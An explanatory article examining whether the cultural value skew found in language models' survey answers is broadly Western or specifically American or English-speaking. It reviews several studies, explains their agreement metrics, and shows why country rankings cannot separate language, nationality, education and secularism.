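# Is the skew in language model values Western, or specifically American and English-speaking?

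## What "Western" can mean, and how a model is compared with a country

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will answer questions from surveys of values, such as how important religion is or whether abortion is ever justifiable. Researchers have compared the models' answers with those of people around the world. The answers match some populations more closely than others, and this pattern is usually called a "Western" skew. Some researchers describe it more narrowly as American, or as a lean towards the English-speaking countries (the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

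Each of these names suggests a different cause, and so a different remedy. Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers and on judgments about which answers are better. Some of those judgments come from other AI systems and some from raters, people paid to write or compare answers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, note that American companies typically train on mostly English text and also employ American raters, so both the text and the raters are possible causes of the skew.

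If the skew comes from English text, more text in other languages should reduce it, and British or Australian values should show up in the answers alongside American ones. If it comes from the raters, a developer could hire raters in other countries. But the skew might instead arise because the writers and raters tend to have a degree and no religion, whatever their country, in which case hiring graduates in Berlin would change very little.

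### Four things in one word

"Western" combines a language (English), a nation (the United States), a level of education and a degree of secularism. Many papers on language models instead use the label WEIRD, which comes from psychology and stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) objected that their colleagues were making claims about all humans from a narrow sample. In one count of leading psychology journals, 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialized countries and 68% from the United States alone. Henrich later said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that his two co-authors coined the acronym as a "consciousness-raising device".

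The acronym combines five traits, but Henrich and colleagues made four separate comparisons: industrialized societies with small-scale ones, Western industrialized societies with non-Western ones, Americans with other Westerners, and highly educated Americans with other Americans. Americans were "outliers among outliers" compared with other Westerners. They were the most individualistic people in the world, and in older survey work that the paper cites, they were also the most patriotic people and the most churchgoing Protestants. College-educated Americans were even more extreme on several measures. They reasoned about morality almost entirely in terms of individual autonomy, while Americans without a college education also appealed to community and to the sacred.

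This makes it hard to call a model WEIRD. Being American and being educated shift individualism in the same direction but religiosity in opposite directions. Americans are more religious than most Westerners, while Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (2025) found that in most countries people with more education are less likely to call religion very important. A model that gives very secular answers therefore resembles educated people more and Americans less. Secularism is also not one of the five traits in the acronym. Henrich and colleagues deliberately left personal values out of their review because everybody already expects those to vary between societies. They looked instead at things psychologists had assumed to be universal, such as susceptibility to optical illusions. Applying their label to answers from a values survey therefore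 goes beyond the evidence they collected.

### The surveys and the map

Most comparisons use the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run since 1981 and covered around 90 countries in its seventh wave, between 2017 and 2022. Researchers often merge it with the European Values Study, whose 2017 round covered 36 countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Great Britain. The European Social Survey (ESS) has no American sample, but it records each respondent's education, income and religion in detail, which helps researchers separate the views of a country from those of a type of person within it. Some studies use the questionnaire of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, which scores countries on dimensions such as individualism versus collectivism.

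Many papers also place models on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, a chart of countries that two political scientists built from World Values Survey (WVS) answers. According to the *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), one axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how much autonomy people have from their kin in planning their lives. Nugent (2009), summarizing Inglehart and Welzel, also places national pride and the rejection of abortion and divorce at the traditional end of the first axis. A summary at KTH, a Swedish university, reports that the map uses ten indicators and that the two axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on them.

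A "country" in these comparisons is a sample of people surveyed in a particular year. Opinions change, so a model's closeness to Britain or Germany depends partly on when each was surveyed. World Values Survey figures in King's College London's *UK now among most socially liberal of countries* (2023) show that 33% of Britons called homosexuality justifiable in 2009 and 66% did in 2022. In the survey's seventh wave, the German interviews took place in 2017 and 2018, four years or more before the British ones.

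### Making an agreement score

An agreement score is a number for how close a model's survey answers are to those of a population. Many papers call the same thing "cultural alignment". Take a single question, "How important is religion in your life?", with four possible answers and these invented percentages:

| Answer | Model | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 10 | 40 | 10 |
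| Rather important | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Not very important | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| Not at all important | 30 | 15 | 35 |

A person gives one answer, so the model's column needs some explaining. Researchers either ask the question many times and count the replies, or read off the probability that the model assigns to each option. They then measure the distance between the columns. One simple way is to take the difference in each row, ignore the sign, add up the four differences and halve the total:

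distance = ½ × (|m₁ − c₁| + |m₂ − c₂| + |m₃ − c₃| + |m₄ − c₄|)

Here m is the model's share for an answer and c is the country's. For Country A the differences are 30, 5, 20 and 15, which gives a distance of 35. For Country B they are 0, 0, 5 and 5, which gives a distance of 5. Subtracting each distance from 100 gives 65% agreement with Country A and 95% with Country B. A study repeats this over dozens of questions, averages the results and ranks the countries.

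Other scores keep less detail. If "very" and "rather" important count as a yes and the other two answers as a no, the model and Country B are both at 30% yes and appear to match perfectly. Rystrøm and colleagues use a score of this sort. They work out the share of a population in favour on each topic, do the same for the model, and calculate the rank correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means only that both lists put the topics in the same order, so a model whose share in favour was 20 percentage points above a country's on every topic would still score 1.

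Western publics also resemble one another, so little separates the country a model matches best from the one it matches fifth best. In the study by Rystrøm and colleagues, which included the United States, Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Brazil, most pairs of human populations correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o and Google's small Gemma models, all from 2024 or earlier. When the prompts varied, their answers on the same topic were less consistent than resampled human answers. A narrow lead for one Western country over another, based on a few hundred noisy replies, is weak evidence that a model's values are closer to that country's.

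Results on single questions can be even stranger. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) compared PaLM, a Google model from 2022, with the full spread of WVS answers. On whether respondents would object to homosexual neighbours, PaLM's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. Johnson also asked PaLM the religion question in several wordings, including how "important" and how "unimportant" religion was, to show how sensitive the replies are to phrasing. More careful studies therefore average over many questions and several wordings of each.

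### Default answers and role-played answers

A model's default answers are those it gives when the prompt names no country or nationality, and its role-played answers are those it gives when told to reply as, say, an Egyptian. Good role-play shows that a model has learned what Egyptians tend to think, but not how it answers an ordinary question from a user in Cairo. Similarly, a model could imitate an American very well without having American defaults. A ranking built from role-played answers shows which countries a model imitates well, and it is easy to misread as a ranking of whose values the model holds.

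Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) ran both kinds of test in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. They put 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's survey to ten models in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a given country's perspective. Naming the country brought the answers closer to that country's than translating the questions did. But the models tested still leaned towards the values of a small group of countries, which included the Netherlands, Germany and Japan as well as the United States.

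Rystrøm and colleagues make the prompt's language the only hint of country, because real users seldom state their nationality. They ask the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, and a second model sorts the imagined replies into for and against. They don't ask for the model's own opinion because direct questions like that draw too much agreement. The replies are still default answers, but of a slightly different kind. They show which public a model defaults to when none is specified, which may not match the opinion it would give as its own.

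### How Americans differ from other Westerners

These distinctions matter because Americans, Britons and Germans answer nearly alike on only some questions. On religion and sexual morality, Americans differ widely from the rest, and the other English-speaking publics mostly answer like continental Europeans (those outside Britain and Ireland). The table gives the percentage of adults who call each behaviour morally unacceptable. The figures come from 2025 surveys by Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, reported in *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026). The American questionnaire used the words "morally wrong" instead.

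| Country | Abortion | Homosexuality | Divorce | Married people having an affair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47 | 39 | 23 | 90 |
| Britain | 20 | 16 | 9 | 81 |
| Canada | 19 | 15 | 11 | 76 |
| Australia | 18 | 15 | 7 | 84 |
| Germany | 15 | 5 | 5 | 55 |
| Netherlands | 18 | 8 | 8 | 67 |
| Sweden | 5 | 5 | 4 | 77 |

On abortion, Britain differs from the United States by 27 points and from Germany by 5. A model that treats abortion as acceptable is therefore a poor match for the average American, but it fits Britain, Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands about equally well. This means the abortion question can't distinguish an English-speaking skew from a European one. The question on homosexuality separates the two groups slightly better, with the three other English-speaking countries at 15 or 16% and the three continental ones at 5 to 8%.

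Western countries group differently depending on the question. Disapproval of affairs is high in all four English-speaking countries and much lower in Germany, though Sweden doesn't fit the pattern. The death penalty may be the most useful question for separating English-speaking countries from other Western ones. In the WVS figures from King's College London, 30% of Americans, 25% of Australians and 21% of Britons call it justifiable, compared with 7% of Germans and 8% of Swedes. France, at 25%, is the exception. The country a model most resembles can therefore depend on how many questions of each sort a study includes.

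Americans also differ from other Western publics on religion. In Pew's 2025 report, 38% of Americans call religion very important in their lives, and Europe, Canada and Australia tend to be less religious. In an earlier Pew survey, reported in Church Times' *Religion more important to faithful in US than those in UK* (2023), the figures were 41% for the United States, 21% for Britain and 5% for Sweden. The British figure is uncertain, since Trust Magazine's *Religion's Importance Varies Around the World*, drawing on Pew surveys from 2008 to 2023, puts it at 10% or lower. Either figure is about half the American one or less. The gap is closing, though, according to Gallup research described in Deseret News (2025).

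The evidence on national pride is much less consistent. In an older poll reported in YouGov's *Young British people are very unlikely to be strongly patriotic*, 49% of Americans called themselves very patriotic, against 32% of Britons and 9% of Germans, which fits the traditional picture of Americans as unusually proud. But in the WVS interviews of 2017 and 2018, about 28% of Germans said they were very proud of their nationality and another 44% quite proud, according to the unweighted counts in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023). Germans seem less willing to call themselves "patriotic" than "proud".

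Pew Research Center's *What Makes People Proud of Their Country?* (2026) reports answers to an open-ended question asked in 2025. About 20% of Americans and 29% of Britons volunteered that they were not proud at all, compared with less than 20% of people in Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Canada and Australia. In many countries the people who said this tended not to support the governing party, so the answers partly depend on who is in power. A model that expresses little national pride could resemble Germans on one of these measures and Americans on another.

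The American average also combines two groups with very different views. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats call abortion morally wrong, counting people who lean towards each party. For homosexuality, the figures are 59% and 20%. The Democratic figures are within six points of the British, Canadian and Australian averages. So a model that had learned only the views of American Democrats would score as closer to Britain than to the United States on these two questions.

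## Country rankings from value surveys

Since 2023, several research groups have ranked countries by how closely language models agree with them. The United States comes at or near the top of nearly every ranking. But in several studies it was the only English-speaking country in the sample, and its lead over Germany, the Netherlands or even Chile depends heavily on how the researchers measured agreement.

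### The first rankings

In *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, Cao and colleagues (2023) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to an early version of ChatGPT. They told it to answer as a person from each of five countries, and compared prompts in English with prompts in the country's own language. According to the literature review in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the answers agreed best with American culture. Only one of the five countries was English-speaking, so the result couldn't show whether the answers would have agreed just as well with British or Australian culture.

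*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used default answers instead. The researchers gave one of the company's Claude models questions from the WVS and Pew's international surveys in English, without naming a country, and recorded the probability of each option. According to the same review, the model agreed best with the populations of the United States, Canada, Australia and "several European and South American countries". That group is much wider than "American" suggests, and its South American countries don't fit "English-speaking" or most uses of "Western".

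*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), by Tao and colleagues, covered 107 countries, the most of any early study. They asked five of OpenAI's GPT models the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map and placed the answers on the map. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were closest to those of the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, a region of the map that includes Germany, the Netherlands and Scandinavia. These two groups are neighbours on the map, so a model placed between them is close to both. The map also reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so two populations can be close together on it while disagreeing on particular questions. For these reasons, the study is better evidence for a broad Western skew than for a specifically American or English-speaking one.

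### Why distance from the United States is a poor test

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari and colleagues measured each country's cultural distance from the United States and compared it with how closely OpenAI's GPT agreed with that country. Agreement fell as the distance grew, but they did not examine which country GPT agreed with most. The result doesn't establish that the model's values are specifically American, because the researchers chose the United States as the reference point, and a culturally similar country could have given almost the same result.

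Suppose, for example, that all values lay on a single scale from 0 to 100, and that a model answered exactly like the Dutch, who score 10.

| Country | Position on the scale | Distance from the United States | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| United States | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Chile | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Turkey | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Egypt | 80 | 60 | 70 |

The last two columns have a correlation of 0.96. A researcher who looked only at distance from the United States would see agreement drop steeply as that distance grew, even though the model was Dutch. To find the real centre, the researcher would have to repeat the calculation with every country as the reference point and compare the results. The Netherlands would fit best here, with a correlation of 1, but the margin is only 0.04, and random variation in the answers could easily hide that in real data.

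Atari and colleagues found that GPT's answers differed more from those of countries culturally distant from the United States, but this can't show that the United States is a better reference point for measuring that distance than Canada, Britain or the Netherlands.

### When a middling country wins

Measuring only the distance between a model's answers and each country's can also mislead, because a model that gives moderate answers to everything will look close to whichever country has moderate values.

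Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with role-played answers in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*. They gave Hofstede's 24 questions to ten models, all from 2024 or earlier. Five were American (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3) and five Chinese (DeepSeek-V2.5, GLM-4 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5). They asked each model to play an average person from one of 20 countries, and repeated every role in 20 languages. The answers stayed close together near the middle of Hofstede's six dimensions, whichever country they named. India would have ranked first by plain distance, but only because its scores are close to the average of all the countries.

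To correct for this, the researchers devised a score called the deviation ratio:

deviation ratio = (distance between the country's people and the average of all countries) ÷ (distance between the model's answers and the country's people)

Both distances are averages over the six dimensions. A country gets a high ratio if its people are unusual and the model still imitates them accurately. If the model's error is as large as the country's distance from the average, the ratio is 1.

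The United States scored 1.99, far ahead of Germany at 1.13. Japan scored 1.03, India and Spain both 1.02, the Philippines 0.98 and France 0.96. Portugal was second from last at 0.62, just above Bangladesh at 0.59. Apart from the American lead, the ranking shows little Western pattern, since India and the Philippines scored higher than France, and Pakistan and Turkey scored higher than Portugal.

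Even the American lead should be read with care, because if a model makes equal errors on two countries, the one further from the average gets the higher ratio. *LLMs and Cultural Values* includes human scores on Hofstede's dimensions, which allow a rough check of how much this matters. It covers 11 countries rather than 20, so its average differs slightly from the one Sukiennik and colleagues used. The table shows how far four populations are from the 11-country average. Dividing that distance by the deviation ratio gives an estimate of the models' error.

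| Country | Distance of its people from the average | Deviation ratio | Estimated error of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 | 1.99 | 12 |
| Germany | 15 | 1.13 | 13 |
| India | 11 | 1.02 | 11 |
| China | 24 | 0.87 | 28 |

By this estimate, the models imitated Americans and Germans about equally well. Most of the gap between 1.99 and 1.13 comes from Americans being further from the average, especially on individualism. The estimate also reproduces the finding that India would rank first on plain distance, which suggests that using a different average doesn't distort the estimate too badly.

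The high American ratio is still informative, because Chinese people are just as far from the average as Americans, yet the models' error for them was more than twice as large. The models had evidently learned something about Americans that they hadn't learned about the Chinese. But the models were role-playing in all of these answers rather than giving their default ones.

### Sixty-six countries and the world average

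*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) has the best ranking for comparing English-speaking countries with one another. It covers the 66 countries and territories in the seventh wave of the WVS, including the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested eight models: Aya 23, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The newest was GPT-5, released in August 2025.

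The researchers selected 144 opinion questions and asked each model to state what percentage of people would choose each option, based on its "understanding of how humans may respond". As in the study by Rystrøm and colleagues, the answers describe what the model says by default about people in general, not its own view.

The agreement score uses the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account. It measures how many respondents would have to change their answer, and by how many steps, to turn one set of percentages into the other. Changing "very important" to "rather important" counts as one step, and changing it to "not at all important" counts as three. For a question with N options:

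agreement = 1 − (Wasserstein distance ÷ (N − 1))

The researchers then average this over all questions. On the invented religion question from the previous section, the model would score 0.73 with Country A and 0.98 with Country B, compared with 65% and 95% on the simpler measure. Even poor matches get fairly high scores, so small differences near the top deserve little weight.

For DeepSeek-R1, the United States scored highest (0.8972), followed by Chile (0.8948). Egypt scored lowest (0.7855), just below Myanmar (0.7881). The American lead over Chile, 0.0024, is like fewer than one respondent in a hundred moving by one step on a question with four options. The countries with high scores across the eight models were the United States, Canada, Chile, Thailand, Mongolia and Slovakia, a group that is hard to describe as English-speaking or Western.

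Germany did surprisingly badly. Liu and colleagues print default scores for ten countries that they later used to test prompts in other languages. These are the averages over the eight models, with English prompts:

| Country | Agreement score |
|---|---|
| Chile | 0.881 |
| Uruguay | 0.863 |
| Argentina | 0.860 |
| Russia | 0.859 |
| Brazil | 0.854 |
| South Korea | 0.846 |
| Japan | 0.842 |
| Germany | 0.841 |
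| China | 0.812 |
| Vietnam | 0.809 |

For DeepSeek-R1 alone, Germany scored 0.8543, 0.043 below the United States. Taken at face value, this gap favours an American skew over a European one. The raw scores are suspect, though, because they would also mean that the models agree with Russians more than with Germans.

Chile's high position probably has the same explanation as India's in the study by Sukiennik and colleagues. Liu and colleagues tested for this by averaging people's answers across all the countries and scoring that average against each country, as if it were another model. They call a model "over-aligned" with a country if it agrees with that country better than the average does, and "under-aligned" if it agrees less well.

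In this comparison, DeepSeek-R1 was under-aligned with Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, meaning that the world's average answers matched those countries' answers better than the model's did. Its score for the United States was about what the world average would get, and it was over-aligned with some other developed countries. Three of the models (Aya 23, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3) didn't beat the world average for any country.

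The researchers also list the countries for which a model's score was within 0.02 of the world average's score. For DeepSeek-R1, these were Australia, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. GPT-4's list had Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United States and Uruguay, and Llama 3's was similar but without the United States and Uruguay. So by this measure, Germany and the Netherlands are alongside Australia and New Zealand. GPT-5's list was quite different, with Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay. These lists aren't rankings, because a country can be missing if the model matched it either much better or much worse than the average did.

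Liu and colleagues also repeated the test for DeepSeek-R1 with a regional average instead of the world average. Within North America, the model was over-aligned with Canada, about level with the average for the United States, and under-aligned with Mexico, Guatemala and Puerto Rico. The United States has the highest raw score, but Canada is the country that the model matches better than expected. This doesn't fit well with the idea that American values are the centre and that other English-speaking countries score well only because they resemble the United States.

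The human data also help explain why some Western countries have low raw scores. People in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Northern Ireland gave answers unlike those in most other countries, but similar to one another's and to those in Australia, Britain and Brazil. Any model that gives roughly average answers will get a low raw score with these populations, even if its answers lean toward theirs.

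### A near tie between the United States, Germany and the Netherlands

The main result against a specifically American skew comes from Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's *LLMs and Cultural Values*. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they tested ten models: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model. They asked each question 12 times for every combination of prompt and model, for a total of 332,640 answers.

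The researchers asked every question in four versions. One version did not specify a perspective, and the models switched between answering as people and answering as machines. Asked how important leisure time was, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that as an AI it did not need leisure. The researchers dropped these answers from the comparison with people. Their default prompt asked the model to reply "from the perspective of a human" and did not specify a country.

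For the ranking, they used 23 WVS questions whose answers vary enough between countries to be informative. They put the average answer to each question on a scale from 0 to 1, then calculated the correlation between the model's 23 averages and each country's. The correlation is high when the model and the population score high and low on the same questions. Like the rank correlation described earlier, it can be high even when one scores consistently higher than the other.

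The table gives results for nine of the 11 countries, averaged over the ten models. The first column uses English prompts with no country named, and the second averages over prompts in all 11 languages, again with no country named. The third uses English prompts that tell the model to reply as a person from that row's country.

| Country | Default answers, English prompts | Default answers, average of 11 languages | Role-played answers, English prompts |
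|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The United States led Germany and the Netherlands by only 0.01 with English prompts, which should favour it if any prompts do. With only 23 questions, that is effectively a tie. Averaged over the prompt languages, Germany came slightly ahead. The large gap is lower in the ranking, between Japan at 0.69 and Brazil at 0.35.

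The survey answers of Germans, Dutch people and Americans correlate strongly with one another, and Japanese answers correlate with them only a little less. A model that resembles any one of these populations will therefore resemble the others too, which is how Bulté and Rigouts Terryn explain Japan's high position. The United States might likewise score well because the models resemble the Dutch, or the Netherlands might score well because they resemble Americans.

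The choice of questions also matters. Ten of the 23 ask whether something is justifiable, including abortion, homosexuality, divorce and casual sex. The researchers picked them because countries disagree about them so much. Americans also tend to be more conservative on these subjects than other Westerners, so the selection may have lowered the United States' agreement with the models. The ranking can't show whether Britain or Canada would have placed higher, because the United States was the only English-speaking country in the sample.

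The role-played column also helps check the deviation ratio. When told to answer as a Dutch person, the models reached a correlation of 0.92 with Dutch respondents, compared with 0.87 for the United States. Sukiennik and colleagues found a large American lead among 20 countries, but those countries didn't include the Netherlands, which models seem to imitate at least as well. The two studies use different questionnaires and scores, so the comparison is loose.

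Role-play can also change the order of countries, as some of Liu and colleagues' figures show. By default, GPT-5's answers agreed less with those of Germans (0.883) than with those of Argentines (0.894) or Uruguayans (0.889). When the prompt told it to answer as someone from each country, Germany rose to 0.913, ahead of Argentina at 0.910 and Uruguay at 0.895. A researcher with only the role-played scores would wrongly conclude that GPT-5's default answers were closer to Germany's than to Argentina's.

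### English or wealth?

A 2025 study, summarized in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, looked for what the countries that best match ChatGPT and Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called, have in common. It used 39 questions based on the nine cultural dimensions of GLOBE, an international research project on culture and leadership. As the researchers had hypothesized, the chatbots' descriptions of themselves were closer to the cultures of countries where English is a main language, and to those of countries with sustained economic productivity and competitiveness.

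This is the most direct support in these studies for an English-speaking skew, because the researchers tested language as a characteristic of countries and didn't rely on the United States alone. But the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Ireland and New Zealand are also all rich. English-speaking countries score higher, and so do economically successful ones, so we can't tell from these results whether English would matter among equally rich countries.

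In *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), Qi, Papyshev and colleagues tried more explicitly to separate such characteristics, though they didn't include language. They compared GPT-3.5 Instruct with 64 countries and territories on 47 WVS questions about social values and attitudes. They chose this already old model because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused more often and put nearly all their probability on one option. The default prompt told the model to act as an average person living in "a certain country", without saying which.

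The researchers then scored every country separately on each of the five letters in WEIRD. "Educated" was average years of schooling, for example, and "Rich" was national income per person. On its own, each of the five was associated with closer agreement with the model. When the researchers put all five into one regression, only "Western" and "Rich" still made a clear difference. Wealth was the stronger predictor, with a standardized coefficient of −0.47, compared with −0.32 for being Western. Negative coefficients mean closer agreement, because the outcome was distance from the model. The result for "Western" only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047).

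Qi and colleagues also grouped the countries by how well GPT-3.5 Instruct could imitate them on each question. One group contained the United States, other English-speaking countries, and parts of western Europe and Latin America. A second contained the main East Asian countries and Russia, and its average agreement with the model wasn't significantly different from the first group's. So the model could imitate rich East Asian populations about as well as Western ones. Japan's high scores in the studies by Sukiennik and colleagues and by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn fit this pattern.

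Naming the country in the prompt reduced the advantage of rich and Western countries but didn't remove it. Qi and colleagues counted the English-speaking countries and western Europe together as "Western", so their regression couldn't detect a difference between the two.

### Which countries gain when the prompt names them

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested newer models than any of these rankings covered: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used 101 WVS questions and people from 13 countries. They measured how much closer a model's answers came to a country's when the prompt mentioned that country, but didn't rank the countries by closeness.

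They did this in three ways. One prompt said that the user was from the country, another told the model to answer as if it were from there, and a third asked how someone from there would answer. The score is the reduction in distance compared with the model's default answer in English:

gain = (distance between the default answer and the country's people) − (distance between the new answer and the country's people)

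If the default answer is 0.30 away from Jordanians and the new answer is 0.20 away, the gain is 0.10. A negative score means that mentioning the country made the match worse.

Asking the model how someone from a given country would answer worked best for three of the four models. For GPT-5.4, it produced an average gain of 0.073, compared with 0.031 for role-play. The gain averaged 0.114 for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, and was 0.093 for India and 0.081 for Russia, but only 0.025 for the United States, 0.018 for Canada and 0.010 for Britain. Gains for these last three countries were low with every model, and with Qwen3 they were negative (−0.012 for the United States, −0.020 for Britain and −0.030 for Canada). Qwen3's default answers were closer to Americans' answers than its predictions of what an American would say were.

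A simple explanation for the small gains is that the default answers were already close to those of these populations, which left little room for improvement. If so, the pattern in the older rankings also holds for models from 2026. But the models might also have learned less about how Western publics differ from one another. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large and obvious differences, such as Jordanians being more religious, better than small ones. Qwen3's errors for these three countries were mostly on trust, democracy and corruption, where the differences are harder to guess. Either cause could produce small gains, so the size of the gains doesn't measure how close the default answers were.

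The language in which people took the survey doesn't seem to fully explain the low gains in Britain, Canada and the United States. The study compared the models with people who had taken the survey in a particular language, which was French for the Canadians. The Kenyans had taken it in English, yet Kenya was among the countries with the largest gains. The sample included no western European country other than Britain, so it can't show whether Germans or the Dutch would have had the same small gains.

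### The rankings compared

The table below leaves out the studies by Atari and colleagues and by Wedgwood and colleagues, which didn't rank countries by closeness to the models. In the three studies that ranked the United States first, clearly or narrowly, among 20 or fewer countries, it was the only English-speaking country. Liu and colleagues included five English-speaking countries, but Chile came almost level with the United States.

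| Study | Models | Type of answer | Who came first, and by how much | English-speaking countries in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues (2023) | ChatGPT | Role-played | United States, out of five countries | United States only |
| Durmus and colleagues (2023) | A Claude model | Default | No single winner: the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries | At least the United States, Canada and Australia |
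| Tao and colleagues (2024) | Five GPT models | Default | English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe together | Several |
| GLOBE study (2025) | ChatGPT and Bard | The chatbots' descriptions of themselves | Countries with English as a main language, and economically competitive countries | Several |
| Sukiennik and colleagues | Ten models from 2024 or earlier | Role-played | United States, with a deviation ratio of 1.99 against 1.13 for Germany | United States only |
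| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Instruct | Default and role-played | No single winner: rich countries and Western countries | Several |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Default | United States, with 0.8972 against 0.8948 for Chile | United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand |
| *LLMs and Cultural Values*, English prompts | Ten models from 2025 or earlier | Default | United States, with 0.82 against 0.81 for Germany and the Netherlands | United States only |
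| *LLMs and Cultural Values*, average of 11 languages | The same ten models | Default | Germany, with 0.75 against 0.73 for the United States | United States only |

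## Why country rankings cannot separate language, nation, education and secularism

A model that agrees about equally with Americans, Germans and the Dutch could have picked up its values from English text, from American raters, from graduates or from people without a religion. These explanations predict different rankings, but the countries in most studies share so many traits that the observed rankings fit several explanations, and the measurements are too noisy to rank Western countries reliably.

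### What each explanation predicts

If English drives the skew, Britain, Canada, Australia and Ireland should match the models about as well as the United States does, and all of them should match better than Germany and Sweden. If the cause is specifically American, the United States should match better than any other country, and its lead over Britain and Canada should be clearest on religion and abortion, where Americans differ most from other Westerners. If secularism is the cause, Sweden and the Netherlands should match much better than the United States.

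If education explains the skew, graduates should match the models better than non-graduates in the same country. Comparing countries is a weaker test, since nearly all rich countries have well-educated populations.

| Explanation | Who should match best | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | All the English-speaking countries | The Netherlands or Sweden level with Britain and Australia |
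| Nation | The United States alone | Britain or Canada level with the United States |
| Education | Countries with the most schooling, and graduates everywhere | Graduates matching no better than their compatriots |
| Secularism | Sweden, the Netherlands, Czechia, Japan | The United States level with Sweden, or a poor match with a very secular country |

The causes could also combine. English and secularism together would put Britain and Australia first, ahead of both the United States and Sweden.

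The traits tend to change together. According to the World Values Survey, as populations become richer and better educated, later generations become more secular and put more weight on self-expression. Relatively few countries are educated but not secular, or secular but not rich.

### A worked example with eight countries

The table covers eight of the 11 countries in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, whose ten models date from 2025 or earlier. A 1 means the country has the trait, and a 0 means it doesn't. "Educated" means adults average at least 12 years of schooling, and "secular" means fewer than a third of adults call religion very important. These are rough codes for illustration. The last column repeats the study's agreement scores for default answers in English.

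| Country | American | English-speaking | Educated | Secular | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Russia | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Egypt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The "American" and "English-speaking" columns are identical. A regression tries to work out how much each trait adds to the score:

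score = a + b₁ × American + b₂ × English-speaking + b₃ × educated + b₄ × secular

Brazil and Egypt have none of the traits, so their average of 0.22 gives the starting value, a. China, whose only trait is secularism, scores 0.24, so secularism adds 0.02. The four countries that are both educated and secular average 0.65, so education adds another 0.41. An educated country that isn't secular should therefore score 0.63. The United States scores 0.82, which leaves 0.19 for being American and speaking English combined.

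The regression cannot divide that 0.19 between English and being American. It could all come from either one, or English could add 0.40 while being American subtracts 0.21. All of these fit the eight scores equally well. Statistics programs usually drop one of the two columns and assign the whole effect to whichever one remains.

The other numbers are hardly more reliable. Without Russia, the educated and secular countries average 0.77, education appears to add 0.53, and the part left for the United States shrinks from 0.19 to 0.07. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are also much richer than Russia, so the "education" effect may be an effect of wealth. The tiny effect of secularism depends on comparing China with only two other countries. China's low score still counts against the idea that secularism alone makes a country match the models.

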